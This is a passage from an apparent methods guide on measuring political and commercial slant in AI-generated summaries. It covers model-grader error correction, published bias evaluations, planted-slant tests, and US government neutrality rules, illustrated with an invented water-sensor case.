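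The simplest measure compares vocabulary. The evaluator collects texts from each side, finds the phrases that one side uses much more often, and scores a new text by which side's phrases it contains. In American politics, "death tax" and "estate tax" are a familiar pair. For the sensors, manufacturers' brochures and laboratory memos could supply the phrases. Anyone can check such a score by hand. But a summary that quotes "outdated manual sampling" to dispute it scores the same as one that endorses it, and the method can't detect missing facts.

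A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled with a frame. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares two older kinds of classifier with generative language models and with coding by hand. Bag-of-words models count words and ignore their order, while encoder models represent each word in its context. Both take little compute to run, but they can assign only the frames in their training data. A classifier trained on news about immigration has no category for a frame such as "safer crews".

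A model grader is a language model that receives written criteria along with the text and returns a label or a score. It needs no training set, and it can read the dossier alongside the summary, so it may detect what the summary left out. Its results depend on the wording of the criteria and the model used, and they can change when the developer updates that model. The rest of this section is mostly about model graders, but the arithmetic for correcting errors also applies to classifiers.

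### Writing the criteria and labelling a sample

The work has four steps:

1. Write the criteria, and test them on texts whose correct label is obvious.
2. Have people label a sample of real summaries without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Compare the two sets of labels, and count missed cases and false alarms separately.
4. Correct the grader's totals for those errors, and give an interval.

Narrow criteria work better than broad ones. Asking a grader "Is this summary balanced?" encourages it to apply its own idea of balance. Asking "Does the summary state that the sensors cannot detect bacteria?" leaves much less room for opinion, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

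*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its grading rubrics. The evaluation uses 596 prompts, each with a short rubric, to measure how well models follow the company's published rules for their behaviour. The team wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the grader reached the same verdicts using the rubric. When the verdicts differed, the team looked for errors in the rubric, in the grader's interpretation of it, and in the human label. Evaluators often assume the human label is correct and don't check it.

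The grader then scores each real response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the median determines whether the response passes. The median reduces the effect of random variation between scores, but it can't remove a bias that all five share.

The labelling form can also bias the labels used to check a grader. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the form showed people the model's verdict beside each item, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards the verdict. This makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

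The evaluator also has to decide whose labels count as correct. The usual corrections treat the human label as the truth, as if people had settled their disagreements. That is reasonable for a claim like "the summary mentions bacteria". But supporters and opponents of the sensors disagreed by 18 percentage points on "the summary is fair", so the evaluator should correct the totals twice, once with each side's labels, and report both results.

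### FIFO and the worth of a flag

Pastorino and Moosavi followed these steps on a large scale. For their dataset, FIFO (*Frame In, Frame Out*), 27 systems produced 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles. A jury of three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in linguistics labelled a random sample of 320 summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure, and the jury agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.62. Nobody measured how well two experts working separately would agree, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the jury's errors.

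By this measure, about 53% of human-written summaries of political news contained framing, as did 31% of those on health and science. Many of the larger models exceeded both figures. The smaller ones often fell below them, which Pastorino and Moosavi attribute partly to the models' poor writing. The method is now more useful than the ranking because the models are old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and Llama.

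The experts agreed with the jury on 77.8% of the summaries it flagged as framed, and they considered 16.3% of the summaries it passed to be framed as well. Pastorino and Moosavi use these shares as weights, so each flagged summary counts as 0.778 of a framed one and each unflagged summary as 0.163.

Suppose, in the invented sensor case, that a grader flags 400 of the assistant's 1,000 summaries. The vendor then revises the assistant's instructions, and the grader flags 200 of the next 1,000. With FIFO's weights, the estimated shares of framed summaries are:

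before: 0.4 × 0.778 + 0.6 × 0.163 = 0.41

after: 0.2 × 0.778 + 0.8 × 0.163 = 0.29

The flags have halved, but the estimate has fallen by less than a third because these weights push every result towards the middle. A batch with no flags would be estimated as 16% framed, and a batch where everything was flagged as 78%.

The weights hold only where framing is about as common as in the labelled sample. A flag, like a positive medical test, is more likely to be a false alarm when the condition it detects is rare. If the vendor's revision removed most of the framing, a larger share of the remaining 200 flags are mistakes, and a weight of 0.778 per flag is too high.

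### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

The alternative is to start from the grader's two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of framed summaries that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of unframed summaries that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Flags come from framed texts that the grader caught and from unframed texts that it flagged by mistake:

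flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an invented sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9, the sensor counts become:

before: (0.4 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.43

after: (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.14

| Flagged summaries | Estimate with FIFO's weights | Estimate from sensitivity and specificity |
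|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The methods nearly agree on the first batch but differ by a factor of two on the second. With these error rates, about 343 of the 400 flags in the first batch are correct (86%), compared with about 114 of the 200 in the second (57%). The grader is the same, but the second batch has fewer framed summaries for it to find and more unframed ones for it to flag by mistake.

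The same problem affects FIFO's own figures. Its two weights and its kappa imply that the experts called roughly 45% of their sample framed, and that the jury wrongly flags about a fifth of unframed summaries. FIFO's estimate of 31% for human summaries on health and science implies that the jury flagged about 24% of them. If the jury's error rates were the same on these summaries, most of those flags were false alarms and the true share of framed summaries could be below 10%. The gaps between systems would change but their order wouldn't, because more flags mean a higher estimate under either correction.

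Even that calculation depends on a guess, because the experts labelled only summaries written by models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a similar gap. It measured a model's errors on pairs of comments that included AI reviews, then assumed the errors would be the same when it corrected totals for pairs written entirely by people. The paper calls this assumption "plausible but untested".

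### How many labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its variance is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the share of n summaries flagged, t is the corrected share, a is the sensitivity and b is the specificity. People have labelled m₁ summaries as framed and m₀ as unframed.

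If the utility's panel has labelled 100 framed and 100 unframed summaries, the 95% interval for the share that are framed is about 0.35 to 0.51 before the revision and 0.06 to 0.22 after it. Running the grader on a million more summaries would barely narrow the second interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten labels of each kind, to decide where further labels will help most. Most summaries are unframed after the revision, so the panel should label more of those.

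The estimate of the 29-point fall is more certain than the estimate of either level, because both levels rely on the same error rates and much of the uncertainty in those rates cancels. The interval for the fall runs from about 22 to 35 points, but this holds only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes before and after the revision.

### When a correction makes things worse

The denominator in the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags framed and unframed texts equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

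*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between models are especially fragile. A grader may spot one model's mistakes more easily than another's, so error rates measured once may not hold for every model. In a test on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A correction that used shared error rates in that test gave an apparently confident result that the better model was worse.

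The same thing could happen with slant. In another invented example, the utility compares its assistant with a rival. The assistant slants 20% of its summaries, mostly with loaded words, and the grader catches 80% of those. The rival slants 25%, mostly through the order of information, and the grader catches only half. With a specificity of 0.9 for both, the grader flags 24% of the assistant's summaries and 20% of the rival's. Correcting both figures with the grader's error rates on the assistant's summaries gives 20% and 14%, so the rival appears less slanted than the assistant because its slant is harder for the grader to detect.

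To prevent this, people should label a sample from each system and each new version of it. Fiedler's simulations also support using PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader's verdicts to refine them. PPI++ loses accuracy more gradually than the Rogan-Gladen correction as the grader gets worse.

Too few labels can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one set of films from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero. If a grader flags nothing, no formula can recover the cases it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in conversations with shopping and booking agents, and concludes that a near-zero flag rate provides almost no information about the true rate.

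### Planting the slant on purpose

An evaluator can measure a grader's sensitivity to slant without relying on anyone's opinion of a text by adding the slant deliberately. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, had a model rewrite each of 60 news articles in nine ways, which gave 540 articles with the same facts and a record of every change. The rewrites used loaded words, a different grammatical agent, or a different order, at three strengths, and each was favourable or unfavourable to someone in the story. Three other models then read the rewrites and the originals. They had to name the type and direction of any framing, then rewrite the framed articles to remove it.

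| Model | Detection F1 | False alarms on clean articles | Planted changes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.25 | 17% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.24 | 25% | 6.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.37 | 75% | 5.4% |

F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds. Here it is the average over four possible answers (no framing and the three types). Random guessing would score about 0.24, so two of the models scored no higher than chance.

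The published scores imply that DeepSeek and Qwen labeled more than 60% of the framed articles as clean. Kimi flagged about 80% of the framed articles, but also 75% of the clean ones. Each model's J would then be between about 0.05 and 0.16, too low for any correction to help. Letting the models reason at length didn't help either, and it lowered all three models' detection scores on the most strongly framed articles.

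All three models detected loaded words best, with F1 between 0.39 and 0.60, compared with 0.19 to 0.31 for order. Changes to order were also the hardest to undo. The models reversed 1% to 4% of them, compared with 4% to 8% of the changes to wording. A model can replace a loaded word without touching anything else, but to undo a change of order it has to compare the positions of all the facts and decide which should come first. In one case DeepSeek correctly reported that an article's order favoured its subject, but left the order as it was.

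The low scores for reversal are partly due to the difficulty of the task. The models never saw the original article, and more than one order can be neutral, so a fair rewrite need not match the original. Liu also didn't test people on the same articles, so human editors might do badly too. But even when a model had correctly named both the type and the direction, it undid only 7% of the changes. If an evaluator asks a model to "neutralise" the sensor summaries for use as a baseline, the baseline will probably keep much of the original slant.

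The same design works on a small scale for the sensors. The evaluator can take the panel's balanced summary and make three sets of altered copies, one that adds "outdated" and "upgrade", one that leaves out the bacteria, and one that moves the false alarms to the end. If the grader catches nearly all of the first set and few of the last, the evaluator can rely on it to check the assistant's wording but not the order of its points.

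### OpenAI's bias scores

OpenAI's test of political bias uses about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics and words a question on each from five positions, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five criteria:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
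- covering one side more than the other without being asked to
- refusing a political question without good reason

Among the older models, o3 scored as high as 0.138 and GPT-4o as high as 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged questions produced more, with liberal ones having a larger effect than conservative ones.

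Since OpenAI's reference answers don't score zero, either they are slightly biased or the grader penalises things that aren't bias. A model's score therefore means little until someone subtracts the references' score. An overall score also doesn't show which criterion caused it. Only the coverage criterion directly measures implicit advocacy, and a model could lower its total by giving fewer opinions while still selecting facts that favour one side.

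OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of them are political, 0.01% of all responses is 1% of the political ones. The true rate could also be higher because the grader may miss cases. If it catches only a fifth of biased responses, an estimate of 0.01% means a true rate of 0.05%. Few ChatGPT users probably see blatant political bias on a given day, but the estimate is weak evidence about how the model treats political questions.

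OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterm elections, refers to this evaluation but gives no new scores. It says that ChatGPT can search the web when people ask about elections, whereas the 2025 evaluation excluded web search.

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested ChatGPT as people use it, through their own accounts. In the last days before the election, the Princeton researchers had 160 Americans in five states with close Senate races send the same political questions, each twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two model graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting had produced it.

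With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. On a seven-point scale, the difference between an answer with memory and one without it was about 0.1 points larger than the noise floor, which is the difference between two answers without memory. The graders found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to lie in emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. These results are preliminary, but they show how a product can be slanted and still pass a test that flags individual answers, because a 0.1-point shift is far too small to make any single answer look biased.

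### Four judges and two encyclopedias

xAI's model Grok writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI presents as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians, using a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
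|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

Claude rated most articles in both encyclopedias as biased, while DeepSeek rated most as neutral. All four judges gave the same label to only 24% of the articles. But every judge rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than the other encyclopedia's, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than the estimated share of biased articles in either one.

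To find out whether the bias had a consistent direction, Vlahos and colleagues compared the ratings with scores that political scientists, rather than a language model, had given each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians of the economic right, while Wikipedia's were slightly more favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. The parties' positions explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. These relationships are much better evidence of a systematic tendency than the neutral rates.

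The prompt defined neutrality in terms taken from Wikipedia's own policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. To check, Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and had the judges re-rate 100 pairs of articles. The label stayed the same in 86% of cases, and they concluded that the definition did not drive the result.

The test is weaker than it sounds because the shorter prompt still described a neutral article as one with "balanced treatment of controversies" and a "neutral tone throughout", which kept much of the definition. Each judge had also rated each article only once, so we don't know how many labels would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. The result in question is Wikipedia's lead in neutral ratings, which averaged nine percentage points. Since 14% of the labels changed, the shorter prompt could have removed that lead or doubled it, depending on the direction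 of the changes. Vlahos and colleagues don't report the lead under the shorter prompt.

They also acknowledge that no people rated the articles. Four judges that agree on a direction may all have learned what a neutral article looks like from Wikipedia, a common source of training text.

### A pull towards the centre

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models to summarise 1,000 news articles in four ways: faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each summary as left, centre or right. Across the models, the label matched the requested slant for 89% to 97% of centre summaries, 12% to 95% of left summaries and 7% to 83% of right summaries. Grok 4 had the highest match rate for both left and right. Most mismatched summaries were labelled "centre". Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models tend to collapse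 towards the centre, possibly because of cautious safety training.

The grader could also explain some of the collapse. It was Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, all of which had labelled 12,000 published articles in an earlier stage of the study. Its agreement with the reference labels in that stage was low (kappa of 0.21), and like the other commercial models, it used "centre" too often. A grader that overuses "centre" would give centrist summaries high scores and the rest low ones even if every model had followed its instructions. Some of the collapse is probably real, since Grok's summaries passed the same grader's check far more often than Qwen's. Working out how much is real would require human labels, to measure how well the grader detects mildly partisan summaries.

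Yoo and Shin came to nearly the opposite conclusion with GPT-4o as the grader, finding that models' news articles leaned left and were rarely neutral. They used different models and didn't ask for neutrality, so both studies could be right. But the studies also used different graders, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the writing.

### When the grader shares the writer's bias

A grader that shares the writer's leaning will tend to treat the writer's slant as normal. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) had eight models write articles with an assigned political preference, then judge the preference of their own articles without being told how the articles had been produced. On political topics, the results leaned towards Democratic positions. Because each model judged its own writing, this lean could come from how the models write, how they judge, or both.

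Companies often use one of their own models to grade the others. In Guo and Wolfe's evaluation, GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also received the highest score, 89%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. The older model may follow the rules better, but a grader biased toward its own style would produce the same result.

The direct test of whether a grader favors its own company's models is to compare its errors, measured against human labels, on that company's texts and on everyone else's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* did this for a judge that shared a developer with one of four models. The judge never saw which model had produced an item, and it underestimated the hallucination rate by 4.1 percentage points for the model from its own developer and 3.9 points for the others. The similarity is reassuring, but the judge made only 24 errors in total, too few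 to reveal a modest preference. Sixteen were missed cases and eight were false alarms, which partly cancelled in the net figure, so an evaluator should also look at each type of error separately.

Vlahos and colleagues included Grok among their judges for the same reason. Grok rated its own encyclopedia as more biased than Wikipedia, which they take as a sign that the bias is in the articles. But Grok's ratings showed the smallest difference of the four judges, so they may still have been somewhat lenient.

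Adding graders from other developers helps if their biases differ. Anthropic checked its Claude grader against GPT-5, and NewsBench checked its grader against expert labels. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may all share a bias, which only the comparison with expert labels can reveal.

Some study designs reduce the effect of a grader's bias. In the Princeton study, if a grader scores everything half a point too Republican, the error cancels out when scores with memory on and off are compared. The evaluator can make a similar correction with the mirrored sensor summaries, which should receive the opposite scores to the originals. If the assistant's summaries average +0.9 on a scale from −3 to +3 and their mirrors average −0.5, the grader is adding about 0.2 in favour of the sensors to both, and the lean it detects is 0.7. Neither design helps if the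 grader misses a kind of slant, such as slant created by order, because it will miss it in both versions.

A grader's errors distort a measurement of slant most when the error rates differ by side. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sensor summaries favour the sensors and 200 favour manual sampling. The grader raises no false alarms, but it detects only half of the first group and 80% of the second. It therefore flags 150 summaries as favouring sensors and 160 as favouring manual sampling, which looks almost balanced. Correcting both counts with the grader's overall sensitivity of 62% gives 242 and 258, which is just as misleading. To recover the true counts, the evaluator has to measure the grader's sensitivity separately for each side, which requires enough human labels on both.

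## Reaching and reporting a verdict when the measures disagree

The water utility in the invented case now has five results for its assistant:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Inclusion gap | The summaries keep favourable facts more often than adverse ones, by 27 points. |
| Constant lean | The lean score averages 0.25 across managers with opposite views. |
| Decision shift | Approval is 8 points higher after the summary than after the dossier. |
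| Fairness gap | Supporters call the summaries fair more often than opponents do, by 18 points. |
| Model grader | Asked whether the summaries are balanced, the grader passes them. |

It would be a mistake to count these as four votes to one. The first two are almost the same measurement. When a dossier has as many facts for a proposal as against it, the lean score follows directly from the two inclusion rates:

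lean score = (0.67 − 0.40) / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.25

The constant lean adds some further evidence, because it was measured on new summaries and remains after the evaluator removes the effect of the manager's opinion. But if someone sorted a fact onto the wrong side, the error would distort both figures. The fairness gap is weaker evidence than it looks, since 11 of its 18 points remain when the text doesn't lean at all. The grader's pass is evidence against slant only if the grader would have failed a slanted summary, which the evaluator still has to check.

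The decision shift deserves the most weight, because the utility wants to know whether managers decide differently than they would with all the facts. The fact counts help explain the shift. Most summaries left out the fact that the sensors cannot detect bacteria, and putting it back removed seven of the eight points. The evaluator can therefore write: "Readers of the assistant's summaries approve the sensors about 8 points more often than readers of the full dossier, mainly because most summaries omit that sensors cannot detect bacteria."

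The interval for the shift is 4 to 12 points, or 3 to 13 after accounting for readers who saw the same summary. If the utility had named 4 points as the smallest shift that matters, the evaluator could be confident that the summaries change decisions, and slightly less confident that the shift is large enough to matter.

This verdict uses the fully informed reader as its baseline. Counting facts against the experts' weights would support a milder verdict, with an excess lean of 0.05.

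### Patterns of disagreement

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage is uneven but decisions don't move. | The missing facts are minor, readers already know them, or the experiment is too small. | Compare the interval with the smallest shift that matters. |
| Decisions move but coverage is even. | Order, wording or hedging favours one side, a decisive fact is missing, or dossier readers overlooked something. | Change one feature of the summary and repeat the experiment. |
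| Raters are divided but decisions don't move. | One side distrusts the assistant, or the sides disagree about values. | Have both sides rate mirrored summaries. |
| The grader is alarmed but people aren't. | The grader raises false alarms, or people can't see what the summary omits. | Give the raters the dossier and check the flags by hand. |

Showing that an explanation doesn't change readers' decisions takes a large sample. With 1,200 readers in each group, the confidence interval extends about four percentage points either side of the estimate, so a measured shift of zero is compatible with a real shift of almost four points. Halving the width of that interval takes 4,800 readers per group.

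The second pattern is the most likely with short sources, because the models that Giannouris and colleagues tested slanted those mainly through wording and order. In the fourth pattern, people's lack of concern is weak evidence that the grader is wrong, since most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was promoting something.

### Planting slants to test the procedure

Liu planted slants in news articles to test individual models. The utility can test its whole procedure the same way, by mixing in batches of summaries whose slant, if any, it already knows. Some batches should favour the sensors, some manual sampling, and some neither. The people and programs doing the measuring mustn't know which batches are which. The planted batches should also vary as much as the assistant's own, because slant is easier to detect in an unusually uniform batch.

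The table gives invented results for 20 batches of each kind, with 50 summaries per batch. A measure catches a batch if it reports a slant in the right direction that is too large to be noise. In the clean batches, any reported slant is a false alarm.

| What the evaluator planted | Fact count | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| A 10-point inclusion gap for the sensors | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
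| A 27-point inclusion gap for the sensors | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| A 27-point inclusion gap against the sensors | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Loaded words for the sensors | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Loaded words against the sensors | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Because of noise (a standard error of 5.1 points), the count detects a real gap of 10 points as statistically significant only about half the time, and a gap of 15 points about 84% of the time. If it had detected far fewer gaps than that, the evaluator would suspect the step that matches summaries to facts.

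These results also show that a pass from the grader is only weak evidence that a batch is free of slant. The grader passes 18 of 20 batches with the assistant's own 27-point gap and 19 of 20 clean ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of such a gap by 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which would lower odds of 4 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1. Twenty batches are too few to pin down the grader's pass rate, but even if it passes only 70% of the slanted batches, a pass would lower the odds by only about a quarter.

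The last two rows show that the grader catches loaded words more easily when they favour the sensors. An assistant that used such words equally for both sides would therefore look biased towards the sensors.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) shows why the size of a planted slant matters as well as its direction. One of its measures compared the vocabulary of two models trained on politically skewed text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic terms, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be more skewed, or that Republican terms may be rarer in everyday language. Nobody knew how strong either model's slant was, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

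Clean texts are necessary because a measure can rank texts well and still have its zero in the wrong place. Rozado checked the vocabulary measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets and found a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. But adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. If Democratic terms are more common in ordinary English, the measure could rank the outlets correctly and still score a neutral text as left-leaning.

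### Many topics and opposite slants

Testing more topics produces more false alarms. If each of the 150 topics in Anthropic's paired prompts were tested at the usual 5% level, seven or eight would be flagged on average even if the model had no slant.

Suppose the utility tests its assistant on ten kinds of proposal. For each kind, it measures the assistant's lean and computes a p-value, the probability of measuring a lean at least that large if there were no real lean. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.1.

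| Rule | Threshold | Kinds of proposal flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for each | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 for each | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.05 × rank / 10, with the smallest p-value ranked first | 4 |

The Bonferroni rule keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less. It suits a report in which evaluators will accuse a vendor of slant on a named topic. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule finds the largest p-value within its own threshold and flags it and all smaller ones. It allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share of the flags to 5% or less, provided the tests are independent. That suits a first screening, after which people examine the flagged topics more closely.

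An average over topics has the opposite problem, because slants in opposite directions cancel. In the mirrored sensor cases, the assistant leaned towards its own two proposals by 0.25 and 0.17. The average is 0.04 if leans towards sensors count as positive, but 0.21 if leans towards the assistant's proposal do.

Ignoring the signs and averaging the sizes avoids the cancelling but exaggerates slant when samples are small. With five summaries per topic and the noise from the earlier tests, a topic's average lean has a standard error of 0.15. An assistant with no slant on any topic would then still have an average absolute lean of about 0.12. The evaluator can subtract the noise:

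spread of the real leans = √(observed variance − noise variance)

If the topic averages have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard deviation of the real leans is √(0.30² − 0.15²), or about 0.26. The evaluator should report this figure next to the average.

### What a combined score hides

A single score is easier to publish than five results. Rozado's report, which the conservative Manhattan Institute published, combines four measures of political preference to rank 20 conversational models, all of them now old:

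- **Vocabulary:** whether the model's use of 2,000 two-word terms, such as "gun violence" and "tax increases", is closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.
- **Policy:** whether its recommendations on 27 topics are left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- **Sentiment:** how favourably it writes about 290 public figures on the left and right.
- **Questionnaires:** its average results on three political orientation tests, each taken ten times.

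To put the measures on one scale, Rozado subtracted the average score on each and divided by the standard deviation, then took the plain average of the four results:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

This has two side effects. A score of zero now means "average for this group of models", not "unslanted". And every measure ends up with the same spread, so a trivial difference on one can cancel a large difference on another. Three invented assistants show both effects:

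| Assistant | Lean score | Decision shift | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 9 points | (−1.22 + 1.22) / 2 = 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 5 points | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 |
| C | 0.26 | 1 point | (1.22 − 1.22) / 2 = 0 |

All three tie at zero, although all three lean towards the proposal and A changes nine times as many decisions as C.

Equal weights also make the four measures look more independent than they are. The vocabulary, policy and sentiment measures all used the same texts. GPT-4o mini labelled those texts for both policy and sentiment, so any political leaning in the model could affect half of the total.

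The total can also hide disagreement. Base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots, leaned mildly left on three of the measures but scored near the centre on the questionnaires. Rozado suggests that base models often answer incoherently, which adds noise and may make their bias look smaller. The same could be true of small chatbots. Four of the five models ranked least biased had seven billion parameters or fewer, though another model of that size ranked 16th.

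Rozado published the combined results only as ranks, without scores or intervals, so readers can't tell how far apart first and tenth place are. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking. The finding about the direction of slant is better supported, because all four measures placed the conversational models left of centre on average.

An evaluator who needs a single number can divide each result by the smallest difference that matters, instead of by the spread among competitors. A decision shift of 8 points then scores 2 if the smallest shift that matters is 4 points, and a score of zero still means no slant relative to the baseline. The evaluator should report the separate results beside the single number.

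### When a measure becomes a target

A measure tends to become less informative once someone is rewarded for improving a score on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the vendor trains the assistant until its lean score is zero. Every summary now gives three facts for the sensors and three against them (the price, the calibration and the false alarms), but still leaves out the bacteria, so most of the decision shift would probably remain.

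There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with slant. Hickok (2026) warns in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, an article on US government purchases of AI, that companies can tune systems to do well on popular benchmarks while problems persist in real use. That is plausible, but Hickok offers no experiment to support it. Huang and colleagues found side effects when they asked for fairness, as did Westwood, Grimmer and Hall when they asked for neutrality, but both teams changed the prompt, not the training.

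RightwingGPT is a more relevant case, since training did change its politics. Its policy recommendations mostly matched its intended leaning, but its vocabulary moved only slightly. Training can evidently change one measure much more than another, so a vendor who has improved one score may not have improved the others.

The utility can withhold one measure from the vendor to check whether a revision reduced the slant or only improved the score. If the lean score falls from 0.25 to 0.02 after a revision but the decision shift falls only from 8 points to 7, the vendor has left most of the problem in place. Testing on new dossiers that the vendor has never seen serves the same purpose.

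### Neutrality rules for US government purchases

For companies that sell AI to the US government, payment can now depend on a verdict about neutrality. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office explained how to apply it that December, in a memo by its director, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo sets out the order's two principles:

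- **Truth-seeking:** models must be truthful, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into their outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" creates a problem for evaluators, because none of the tests in the sensor case can detect a developer's intention.

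The memo requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. A card often includes benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't specify which. An agency may also request a second tier of information, which includes the results of bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics, if it thinks it needs them. The memo sets no baseline, required measure or pass mark. It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

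Hickok objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that the memo doesn't specify how detailed their documents must be. Also, agencies only have to change existing contracts where practicable, and most of the major developers already had contracts.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause stating that a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behaviour. This is close to the definition of slant, and it applies whether or not the slant is intended. Vendors must run and document tests for bias, including paired prompts where feasible, repeat them every year and provide a summary on request. The department can withhold payment if a vendor fails to correct a violation.

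But this clause doesn't name a baseline or a threshold either, so the sensor assistant's vendor could choose the most flattering baseline and truthfully say it had tested for bias. The choice of test matters too, because a model can pass a paired-prompt test and still give slanted answers by default, which is the behaviour the clause addresses.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, changed its rules several times in 2026. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government test a system with its own benchmarks and never disclose them. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by Baker Botts, pointed out that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The June draft required the government to reveal its benchmarks only when it penalised a vendor for bias (Pullin, Kramarczyk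 and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The software industry group BSA asked for widely available evaluation methods instead.

Vendors can't train their models to pass a secret test, but they also can't check whether the test has a sensible baseline or detects both sides' slant equally well. The government could publish the test's baseline, its criteria and its results on text slanted on purpose, and keep only the questions secret.

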